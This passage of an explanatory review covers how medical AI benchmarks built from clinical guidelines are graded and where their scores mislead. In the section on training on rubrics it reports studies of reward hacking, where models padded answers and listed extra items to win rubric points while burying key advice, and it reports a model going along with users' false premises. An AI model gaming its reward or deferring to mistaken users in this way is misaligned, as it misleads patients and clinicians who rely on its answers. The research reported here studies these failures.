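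Zhao and colleagues did a more careful check. Their grader was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that was not among those tested. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged 1,296 criteria in the answers to 159 of the laboratory-report items. The majority vote of the three was the reference. Most criteria were not met, so the researchers used macro-F1, which measures accuracy separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two:

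F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (2 × correct calls + false alarms + misses)

The grader's macro-F1 was 0.930. For a comparable physician figure, the researchers compared each physician with the other two, with a fourth settling any disagreement, and the average was 0.904. The grader therefore agreed with a group of physicians about as well as a single physician did, though the two were measured against slightly different references and the gap is too small to show that the grader was better. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Zhao and colleagues did not check the grader on the short written cases, which supply nearly half of the benchmark's points.

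Agreement varied with the kind of criterion:

| Step in the reasoning | Grader's macro-F1 | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant results | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Calculating scores or indices | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Matching the case to published evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Avoiding listed safety errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |

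Agreement was highest on calculations, where graders can compare numbers, and lowest on applying evidence, where they have to decide whether the answer used the right rule for the patient and reached the right conclusion. For example, if the rubric calls for "high risk of advanced scarring" and the answer says scarring "should be ruled out soon", one physician might accept it and another might not.

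The mix of answers probably contributed too. For matching evidence, judging by the published figures, the grader and the physicians agreed that 270 of 318 criteria were not met, often perhaps because the answer cited no source at all, which is easy to spot. For applying evidence, they agreed that 72 of 153 were not met and disagreed on 23, so they more often had to weigh what the answer said. The physicians also differed among themselves, and one of the three agreed much less with the others. A better grader won't resolve disagreements between competent doctors about whether an answer meets a criterion.

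The grader did worse than the physicians only on safety errors, where mistakes can have a large effect on the Evidence Trace Score. Judging by the figures, it agreed with the physicians on 14 errors and disagreed on six other criteria. Each disagreement could wrongly cancel an item or wrongly keep it.

Other researchers have found that model graders tend to be stricter than physicians. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, every candidate grader gave lower scores than the physicians did. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on online consultations in China, physicians and a model grader agreed less on criteria that earn credit (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on criteria that describe faults (0.92). Physicians were more willing than the grader to accept that an answer had made a point. If a grader is equally strict with every model, the scores are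 too low but the models' ranking stays the same.

Using several model graders may not improve agreement with clinicians much. In GAPS, Chen and colleagues took the majority vote of three models and had clinicians audit a sample, but they published no agreement figures. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five model graders with clinicians. Even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and a jury of models improved agreement only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a grader separately on each criterion, because a grader with good average agreement can still be unreliable on one of them.

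### Scoring by hand

Many smaller studies use human graders instead of models, but this doesn't make their scores more reliable. Tunçekin and Aktaş (2026), in *Performance of large language models in urological decision support*, put 105 questions about kidney stones to four models. Two urologists scored each answer against the European guideline as 0 (non-compliant), 1 (partly compliant) or 2 (fully compliant). Before they discussed their differences, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.28 and 0.32, conventionally called fair. They then agreed on a score for every answer.

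After that discussion, the four models averaged between 1.81 and 1.87 out of 2, with no significant difference between them. These scores depend on how two urologists resolved a lot of disagreement, and another pair might have settled on different ones.

Part of the low kappa may be an artifact, however, because no answer got a final score of 0, and kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly all the scores are alike. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), four physicians judged whether a program had classified individual medical statements correctly. All four agreed in 85% of cases, yet a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.16, because almost every label was "correct". Similarly, two raters who each mark 95% of statements as correct would agree 90.5% of the time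 by chance, so if they agree 92% of the time, their kappa is only 0.16. Researchers should therefore also report the raw percentage of agreement, which Tunçekin and Aktaş did not.

AMEGA scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the testing procedure as well as the model. In the original study by Fast and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 41.9 out of 50. Vladika and colleagues also ran AMEGA, with GPT-4o as the grader, and their best system scored about 31.5, even though it used OpenAI's o1, which is newer and could consult the relevant guidelines. Fast and colleagues had improved answers by asking the questions again, while Vladika and colleagues used their own fact-checking method. The graders may also have differed.

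### Longer answers score higher

A rubric gives credit for each point an answer covers and usually does not deduct for padding, so a system that writes more has more chances to earn credit.

Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same 406 items. One model's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and the other's from about 800 to 2,500. Scores rose with length in both models, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters. The answers were in Chinese, so 1,000 characters is roughly 600 English words.

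Some of that gain may be deserved, because a detailed answer can contain more useful advice, and the experiment cannot separate useful detail from items mentioned by luck. The grader may also be biased toward longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites several studies in which model graders preferred the longer of two answers of similar quality. Length may also affect the human comparison in AMEGA. A recent medical graduate scored 25.8 out of 50, far below GPT-4, but people rarely write as much as a language model, and each AMEGA question has about ten things to mention.

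To correct for length, Zhao and colleagues subtracted 0.0000575 from an answer's score for every character above the median length and added the same amount for every character below it. An answer that scored 0.50 and was 1,000 characters over the median would drop to about 0.44. The correction did not change the ranking of the ten models on the laboratory reports. On the short written cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote about twice as much as most of the others, fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3.

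Correcting for answer length can matter more when a developer compares two versions of one model. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that extra medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 percentage points but also made its average answer more than 50% longer. After the correction, the gain was 4.6 points.

No single length penalty suits every benchmark. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses 0.029 per 1,000 characters for one version of HealthBench and 0.078 for another. Developers also adapt to a penalty once they know about it. *MDIA* (2026) describes instructing its system to cut filler but never doses, thresholds or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score improved. Very short answers scored worst because they omitted content the rubric required. Here the penalty seems to have encouraged the kind of answer a busy doctor would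 want, though the same method could lead a system to write for the rubric instead of the reader.

### Credit for naming the source

Some designers give credit for naming the source of a recommendation, as in "start treatment, because the current national guideline recommends it at this level", so that a doctor can check the advice instead of having to trust it. Under this scoring, a correct answer that says only "start treatment" can receive a low score.

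In Med Evidence Bench, a criterion for matching evidence requires an answer to state the relevant rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. The question only asks the system to interpret the case, so an answer can reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose these points. On average, the ten models earned 0.165 of the available credit for matching evidence and 0.366 for applying it, and every model did better at applying it. The lower figure must partly reflect answers that used a rule without citing it, since a model is unlikely to apply a rule it failed to find.

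Zhao and colleagues defend requiring citations because a clinician needs the source to verify the advice. They acknowledge that the score also measures whether a model cites sources without being asked. This has a large effect on the total score, because nearly a third of the credit-earning criteria for the laboratory reports require a citation.

Tan and colleagues asked models for sources in CPGBench, and the models mostly failed to name them. In the detection task, the models recognized between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7%. Some of the failures were probably invented guidelines, which would mislead anyone who tried to look them up. Others may have been marked too harshly, because the grader accepts only a nearly complete title and checks it against a single document. Several bodies publish the same advice on common conditions,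 so a system that names another body's guideline with an identical recommendation scores zero.

CPGBench scores whether a system can name the guideline's title separately from adherence, so a system can get the point for good advice without naming its source. But the summary average gives titles the same weight as recognition and adherence. GPT-5 leads DeepSeek-R1 by 6.5 percentage points on that average, but by only 1.5 when titles are left out.

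## Is a guideline a better reference than doctors' own judgement?

For the best-known rubrics in medical AI, doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and used their own judgement, not guidelines, to decide what a good answer should contain. Anyone who proposes guidelines as the reference has to show that they improve on that judgement.

### Rubrics that doctors write

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations between a user and a chatbot. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar benchmark in Chinese. Language models generated most of the conversations from situations the physicians had listed. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones an answer meets.

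Most criteria apply to one conversation. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a subset, HealthBench Consensus, in which 34 other criteria recur across 3,671 conversations. Several physicians validated each of these 34, which cover critical behaviour such as recognizing an emergency and sending the person to hospital.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses conversations that physicians held with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) chose 525 of these conversations from a pool of 15,079. The selected conversations cover advice about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research. In about a third of them, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. Conversations that recent OpenAI models had handled badly are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the pool. At least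 three physicians wrote and revised each rubric.

Other physicians, working in their own specialties with web access and no time limit, scored 43.7 out of 100 on the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors who list what a good answer should contain probably list more than most doctors would include when writing one. The rubrics therefore describe what doctors consider an ideal answer, which differs from what doctors do in practice.

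In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional and traced about 86% of those about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document. Large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time in practice. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts defer to such documents when given an abstract grading task and leave out part of what they know from treating patients. The 86% doesn't prove this, because a criterion can match a guideline that its author never consulted. But if most clinical criteria already agree with published guidance, replacing doctors with guidelines would change fewer reference answers than one might expect.

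### The case against expert opinion

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion instead of high-grade clinical evidence. The team, mainly from Qhala, a Nairobi technology company, argues that this can turn regional biases and individual doctors' habits into a standard for everyone. They expect the most harm in poorer countries, because HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may conflict with local guidelines. In GAPS, the lung cancer benchmark, Chen and colleagues add that the HealthBench paper gives no clear reason why some criteria earn more points than others, so different items may follow different standards.

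Mutisya and colleagues propose to link each criterion to a clinical practice guideline under version control, the system programmers use to track changes to their code. Anyone could then see which edition of the guideline an answer had to match. The GRADE rating of the evidence behind a recommendation would determine how much the criterion counts. Overrides would adjust a rubric to its context, for example by accepting a second-choice drug at a clinic that cannot obtain the first. Patients' later outcomes would also feed back into the scoring.

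Weighting rubric items by the certainty of their evidence has a serious flaw if designers apply it literally, because certainty doesn't measure importance. Adrenaline is the standard emergency treatment for a severe allergic reaction, but nobody has run a randomized trial that withholds it from people who are collapsing. The evidence therefore gets a low rating, and the rubric's most urgent advice could count for less than a remark about a well-studied skin cream. The strength of the recommendation would be a better weight, since a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence when a life is at risk. Certainty is more useful for checking whether an answer sounds too confident, which is how Gumus uses it in EvidenceAgentBench.

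Overrides bring back the problem that the proposal is meant to solve, because a doctor relying on experience will usually decide which departures from the guideline are acceptable. However, others can challenge an override if it is written down.

Guidelines alone would not remove regional bias. In CPGBench, for example, nearly nine tenths of the recommendations come from five rich countries. Removing the bias depends on using local guidelines, as Mutisya (2025) set out to do with Kenya's national guidelines in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*.

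Nobody appears to have built and tested the whole proposal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve African AI evaluation projects and lists this one among the two that did not run any models. Other projects have built parts of it. Chen and colleagues generated rubrics from a guideline with a process modelled on GRADE, though only for lung cancer, and Med Evidence Bench records the version of each source. These projects were not designed to test the proposal directly, which would require scoring the same answers against rubrics based on guidelines and rubrics based on doctors' judgement, then comparing both sets of scores with an outside measure of quality.

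### Where doctors disagree

HealthBench also includes physicians' marks on answers, so researchers can measure how much doctors' judgement varies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of the benchmark's 34 shared criteria. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the pairings of an answer with a criterion.

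The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so kappa is only a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in verdicts came from each source. The identity of the physician explained 2.4%, which means few doctors were consistently harsh or lenient. The criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case, and the researchers interpret it as noise in doctors' judgement.

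The 81.8% figure overstates the noise. The statistical model has no separate term for the answer, so the figure also includes variation that arises because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. As a rough correction, the published figures give a total variance of about 0.18, of which disagreement between physicians on the same case accounts for about 0.11, or about 60%. That is still a lot, but much of the rest is what a benchmark is supposed to detect.

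The clearest pattern involved what the physicians did not know. A different group of physicians had already labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty.

| Conversation | Cases where physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

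Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement between doctors, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No doctor marked a case twice, so it is unclear how much of the rest comes from doctors who would mark the same answer differently on another day.

### Would a guideline reduce the disagreement?

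Mutisya and colleagues worry about the habits of individual doctors. Judging by the 2.4%, those habits seem to matter little when doctors apply a criterion, but they may matter more when doctors write one. A doctor who orders a blood test that most colleagues skip might add it to a rubric, and every system that leaves it out would lose points. Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this, because their data cover only the 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. The 48,000 or so criteria written for single conversations leave more room for personal habits.

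A guideline cannot supply missing facts about a patient either. But checking an item against the recommendation's conditions can show the item's writer which facts are missing, such as information about the 31-year-old woman's partners in the screening example.

GRADE ratings should be most useful when the evidence is unclear, but physicians split no more often on conversations involving medical uncertainty than on others, which is awkward for the proposal. One possible reason is that many criteria for these conversations are about whether the answer admits the uncertainty, and doctors can agree on that even if they would treat the patient differently. Of the seven themes, criteria about hedging did have the lowest rate of splits, at 19.2%. If this explanation is right, doctors might still disagree about which treatment the rubric should recommend.

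Many of the criteria also concern matters that guidelines rarely settle. A guideline can define when a feverish baby needs emergency care, for example, but leave open whether a chatbot's warning is clear enough for a frightened parent. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the shared criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement). By majority vote, 70.3% were normative. This figure is rough, because the models agreed only moderately and the share each labelled normative ranged from 71% to 91%.

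This does not contradict the 86% that Kaul and Khurshid found, which comes from a different benchmark and counts only criteria about clinical facts and decisions. HealthBench's shared criteria mostly describe good behaviour in a conversation, where doctors' judgement is hardest to replace.

Guideline panels also exercise judgement, as Kaul and Khurshid point out when they call guidelines consensus statements. But panels have an advantage over a doctor writing a rubric because they publish their reasoning, while the doctor usually leaves no record of how they reached the same conclusion.

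For factual claims, the case for an outside reference is stronger. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 HealthBench cases where GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 66.2% of cases. Without an independent answer, the data are consistent with GPT-4.1 being right 66% of the time and the physicians 88%, but also with GPT-4.1 being right every time and the physicians 79%. More votes from doctors would measure agreement more precisely but wouldn't show who is right. A guideline or a trial could settle some of these cases.

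Kaul and Khurshid would use real treatment outcomes as the reference, for instance by asking a model to predict the results of randomized trials. This would avoid relying on panels or individual doctors, but it would test only knowledge of treatment effects. Of the 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models that Kaul and Khurshid considered, only 16 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real outcomes.

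### Using both

A rubric can draw on guidelines for some criteria and doctors' judgement for others. Guidelines are the natural reference for thresholds, drug choices and the timing of tests. Doctors are better placed to judge whether an answer asks the right question first, states the main point clearly and suits the person reading it. If designers label each criterion as based on a guideline or on doctors' judgement and report the two sets of scores separately, readers can see whether a system lacks medical knowledge or communicates badly.

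Several benchmark designers already combine published evidence with doctors' judgement. In Med Evidence Bench, doctors write the criteria and link each medical claim to a source. Zhao and colleagues also bar physicians with a direct conflict of interest, including one involving an organisation that writes guidelines, from making the final decision on a criterion. Gumus instead drafted rubrics from Cochrane reviews and then asked physicians to check them. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI tested ChatGPT for Clinicians, three doctors independently specified the correct sources for each of 355 examples. Rubric designers could link criteria to evidence in the same way.

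Some cases remain hard even when a benchmark combines references. If doctors still disagree after an item writer has supplied the missing facts, a designer could collect more than two verdicts on those cases and report the score on them separately. A system would then not lose points for agreeing with a respectable minority of doctors.

### Training on the rubric

Mutisya and colleagues want guideline-linked criteria mainly as rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is a reasonable way to improve a medical model, but it makes the same criteria less useful for testing that model.

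Developers already train on rubrics of this kind. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 randomly chosen HealthBench conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *Health-SCORE* (2026) turns physician-validated rubrics into more general criteria, uses those for training and evaluates the results on HealthBench. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes using physicians' feedback both to measure the company's models and to improve them.

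Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* how such training can go wrong. They trained a small model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade its answers against rubrics. Three stronger models checked the grader's decisions. Among criteria that the cheap grader had newly credited, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only some of a criterion's requirements. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but even then, judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

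The way a rubric adds up points can cause similar damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics that add up points, then scored it on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and on its shared physician criteria, which were not used in training.

| Model | HealthBench score | Score on the shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
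| After training on added-up points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training, the model wrote answers about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both shared criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3. A model can therefore make up for omitting the key recommendation by naming extra items.

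Grouping the criteria and giving the model credit only if it met every criterion in a group recovered part of the loss, but did not restore the original score on the shared criteria. A language model did the scoring, so the experiment cannot show how doctors would have rated the answers.

These rubrics were not tied to guidelines, and linking them to guidelines would not necessarily prevent the problem. A model could list every recommendation about high blood pressure and earn the points for the one that applies. A reward for a single decision is harder to inflate. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) rewarded a model for correctly predicting how appropriate a scan is under the American College of Radiology's criteria. Since a model could guess the right label, some versions also earned a reward for reasoning that resembled expert examples.

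Training a model on the recommendations used to test it weakens the test, even if the developer isn't trying to cheat. Suppose a designer samples 500 of the 32,155 recommendations in CPGBench to estimate how often a model follows all of them. If the developer trained the model on those 500, its advice on them may improve, which is good for patients, but a score of 80% no longer estimates how often it follows the rest.

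Even with a random split between training and test items, a model can learn what a particular set of rubric writers tends to reward. Several medical societies may also publish the same recommendation, so a test item can repeat a training item under a different title. Designers could keep whole topics out of the training data, remove duplicate recommendations across societies, and use a grader that played no part in training. They could also test models on recommendations that panels changed after training ended, because a model that had only memorised the earlier advice would get those items wrong.

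## What do models score on guideline-based benchmarks, and what does the pattern mean?

Language models can usually state what a guideline recommends, but they often fail to use the recommendation when advising on a patient. Most benchmarks built from guidelines show some version of this gap. It could be a real weakness in applying knowledge, or it could come from the tests, if questions about patients have a harder format and a stricter rubric than questions about guidelines. It could also come from training, if models have memorised guideline text without learning to use it.

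### Recall and use in Med Evidence Bench

The most recent scores come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested ten systems from 2026 on Med Evidence Bench. Two, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, are medical products. On the 319 multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend, the weakest system got 311 right and the strongest 318, which gives Evidence Trace Scores of 0.975 to 0.997. The systems scored far lower on the benchmark's other two levels.

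| System | Short written cases | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 | 0.374 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.453 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 | 0.213 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 | 0.345 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.378 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.374 | 0.313 |
| OpenEvidence | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.322 | 0.328 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 0.318 | 0.253 |
| Spark X2 | 0.292 | 0.182 |

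Eight of the ten systems did worse on the laboratory reports, where the system has to diagnose the patient itself. OpenEvidence did better on them and came first. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.19, though with ten systems the true figure could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73.

On the laboratory reports, the systems earned an average of 0.770 of the credit for spotting the relevant results, 0.392 for calculations and 0.160 for recommending next steps. They made few of the listed safety errors, averaging 0.955 on safety. Scores also varied a lot by disease. Every system scored at least 0.667 on acute pancreatitis, but the average on autoimmune diseases, which had only six items, was 0.023.

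Zhao and colleagues did not have physicians take the test, so a good doctor's score is unknown. That score might be well below 1, since physicians got 43.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional.

### Conversations and cancer cases

CPGBench tests older models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, on far more items. Tan and colleagues report how many of the 32,155 recommendations each model recognized in a conversation and how many it followed when writing the doctor's next reply. The last column covers only the 6,632 safety-critical recommendations.

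| Model | Recognized | Followed | Followed, critical recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

The first column seems to measure careful reading more than knowledge of guidelines, although Tan and colleagues treat it as a measure of knowledge and call the gap between recognizing and following recommendations a "know-do" gap. In the recognition task, the doctor in the conversation has already given the advice, so the model only has to find it, which is often possible without having known the recommendation. GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, recognized the same share of recommendations,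 but GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between recognizing and following is only about 0.36.

A reply can be reasonable without following the recommendation. The model gets one turn and no instructions, and it might sensibly ask a question first or address another of the patient's problems. All eight models recognized a larger share of the critical recommendations than of the full set but followed a slightly smaller share. The lower scores for following critical recommendations are harder to excuse, because a doctor should not put those off.

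In GAPS, the lung cancer benchmark, Chen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for the best model. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual questions, 0.70 on explanations and 0.68 on decisions that the evidence clearly covers. It fell to 0.45 only on decisions that the evidence does not clearly cover, where the other four models scored below 0.35. Claude Opus 4 had already dropped to 0.42 on the clearly covered decisions.

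The last level has only seven items, and their reference answers are a language model's inferences from related evidence. A low score there can reflect either bad reasoning or a different defensible answer. The safety figures are just as uncertain. Claude Opus 4 made 3.3% of the listed dangerous errors on factual questions and 25% on the uncertain decisions, which is about four out of 16, judging by the number of such errors in the rubrics.

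Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on reworded versions of the questions. Adding irrelevant details lowered its score on clear decisions only from 0.62 to 0.60, but adding a false premise lowered it to 0.33. The rubric stayed the same, so a change in scoring can't explain the drop. This result suggests that the model tends to go along with a mistaken user, which could matter a great deal in a real conversation.

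Li and colleagues tested 25 models on MedGUIDE, the multiple-choice test built from cancer decision trees. GPT-4.1 did best, followed by OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o4-mini. Larger open models were not reliably better than smaller ones, and the medical models all scored poorly. Meditron-70B, which was built on an older general model, scored 0.230, little better than guessing among five options.

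Li and colleagues argue that MedGUIDE tests more than knowledge. They found that models' rankings on MedGUIDE had a correlation of 0.85 with their rankings on a medical knowledge exam and 0.71 with their rankings on a test of following instructions. The 0.85 correlation weakens the argument. If an ordinary exam ranks models in nearly the same order, MedGUIDE adds little to a comparison between them, though it may still show where a particular model goes wrong.

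### Progress from 2022 to 2024

Scores in this field go out of date quickly. *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines* (Khattak and Townend, 2026) tested 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 201 patient scenarios. The scenarios came from 43 guidelines by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for England's health service, and covered conditions including heart disease, high blood pressure, kidney disease and diabetes. The models had to recommend drugs strictly according to NICE guidelines. They made 118,992 recommendations, about 35 per model for each scenario, because most patients needed several drugs and the researchers tried several kinds of prompt.

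The score was F1, which here penalizes both missed drugs and wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × right drugs ÷ (2 × right drugs + wrong drugs + missed drugs)

If NICE recommends four drugs and the model names three of them plus one wrong one, its F1 score is 6 ÷ (6 + 1 + 1), or 75%. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) scored 32.1%, GPT-4 Turbo, the best model from 2023, scored 45.7%, and o1-preview (2024) scored 73.0%. Scores were lower for patients with several diseases, and even the best models sometimes suggested a dangerous treatment.

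These figures are out of date, because all the models are at least two years old. They show that models quickly got better at using guidelines over a period when exam scores were already high. A weakness in a 2024 or 2025 model is therefore poor evidence about a current one.

### When a test is too easy

Tests that depend more on recall stop distinguishing between models sooner. On Med Evidence Bench's guideline questions, the scores of any two of the ten systems differed by at most seven questions out of 319, and their margins of error overlapped. This is known as a ceiling effect. AusClinBench, which has 142 questions on current Australian rules, also did not distinguish between its highest-scoring models, although scores across all 28 models varied widely.

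Models reach the maximum score most easily in small studies of a single disease. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the free websites of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen in May 2026 on dietary advice for 36 invented patients with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. Without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, three clinicians checked the advice against seven points from international guidelines, such as enough protein and a late-evening snack. The median score for all four chatbots was 7 out of 7.

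The prompt made this easier because Liu and colleagues wrote it from the topics the guidelines cover. It asked for daily protein intake, meal frequency and eating pattern, which are all on the checklist. A patient who typed "what should I eat?" might have received different advice.

Qwen's median score also hid its poor answers for 12 patients recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, a state of confusion that occurs when the liver fails to clear toxins from the blood. Guidelines advise against routinely cutting protein in these patients, because they lose muscle. Qwen averaged 5.36 points on these cases, while the other three models averaged at least 6.92. Eleven of Qwen's 12 answers contained a major error, usually about protein, and the clinicians judged that eight of them could cause harm. Qwen's answers for the other 24 patients were nearly perfect, so its overall median stayed at 7.

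ChatGPT made no major errors in 36 answers, but with so few cases, the researchers' margin of error includes true rates up to about 10%. Each chatbot also answered each case only once. A perfect score on such a short test can rule out frequent mistakes but not occasional ones, and the test can't show that a later model is better.

### How much is format?

Med Evidence Bench scores drop from 0.98 to about 0.3 between very different tasks. The guideline questions offered answer options and named the guideline to recall. The other two levels required free text, and their rubrics let one safety error cancel the credit for an item and rewarded naming sources, which the prompt had not asked for. Zhao and colleagues did not match the levels by disease and warn against attributing the differences to difficulty alone.

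The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the rubric affects scores. If all the credit-earning criteria for the laboratory reports counted equally, and safety errors cancelled no credit, the ten systems would average about 0.33. Without the criteria that require a source, the average would be about 0.40. The rubric also credits next steps, which some systems may have left out because the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. Without those criteria as well, the average would be about 0.53. A large gap would remain, but a good deal of the original one may come from mismatches between what the prompts requested and what the rubric rewarded.

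GAPS is a fairer comparison because questions at every level require free-text answers, and their rubrics came from the same process and have about the same number of criteria. GPT-5 scored only 0.04 lower on clear decisions than on factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on both, but the gap for Claude Opus 4 was large. Small differences mean nothing with only 17 decision items. Still, these scores suggest that strong models from 2025 could already apply a clear recommendation about as well as they could state one, at least for lung cancer.

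The cleanest way to test the effect of question format is to change only the format. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests the same models on the same medical exam questions with and without answer options, so any change in score comes from removing the options. Researchers could do the same with guideline questions, and could also remove the name of the guideline. If a model scored 98% with the options and 60% without them, its near-perfect recall would be partly an effect of multiple choice.

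### How much is memorised text?

Guidelines are public documents, and many are probably in models' training data. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce passages from guidelines and research papers. Models with extra medical training reproduced more than the general models they came from. The researchers read a sample of 800 of these passages, half of them from guidelines, and found 118 with information about drugs, 39 with guidance on patient care, and some boilerplate.

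Doctors memorise guidelines, so a test of recall should reward a model that has done the same, but not one that has memorised the test questions. *From Small to Large* checks for memorised questions by giving a model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the hidden question. Most guideline-based benchmarks use newly written questions, so this is less of a worry than it is for licensing exams, at least until developers train on the published questions.

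Memorised text could still explain the pattern if it helps models recall guidelines but not apply them. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained several models on the 55 decision trees behind MedGUIDE and then tested them without the trees. Most improved only slightly, but Meditron-7B's very low score nearly doubled. Eight passes over 55 trees is little training, though, and more varied examples might work better.

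Another approach is to test a model on guidelines published after its release, which it cannot have memorised. Tan and colleagues examined 20 such cases for GPT-4o and found that the method works less well than hoped. Some new guidelines repeat old advice, such as the 2024 American recommendation that everyone aged six months or older have a yearly flu vaccine, which also appears in the 2022 version. Other recommendations rest on earlier papers or require only tact, such as encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. In some cases the grader was too lenient.

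A benchmark designer would therefore have to pick out the recommendations that really changed. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) does this with a benchmark of guideline revisions, and finds that models recognize a revision more reliably than they fully adopt it.

### Giving the model the guideline

If a model fails because it can't recall a recommendation, it should succeed once it has the text. Several researchers have tested this by giving models the text, with mixed results. On AusClinBench, most errors disappeared when the models received the rule. Its questions cover matters such as drug subsidies and billing, where a model can hardly work out the rule for itself but needs little judgement to apply it. Khattak and Townend found that supplying the latest NICE recommendations improved the performance of all the most recent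 models.

On MedGUIDE, supplying the decision tree also improved most models, and it doubled Meditron-70B's score from 0.230 to 0.462. But Meditron-70B still got more than half the questions wrong even though the tree contained the answers, so lack of knowledge explains only some of its errors.

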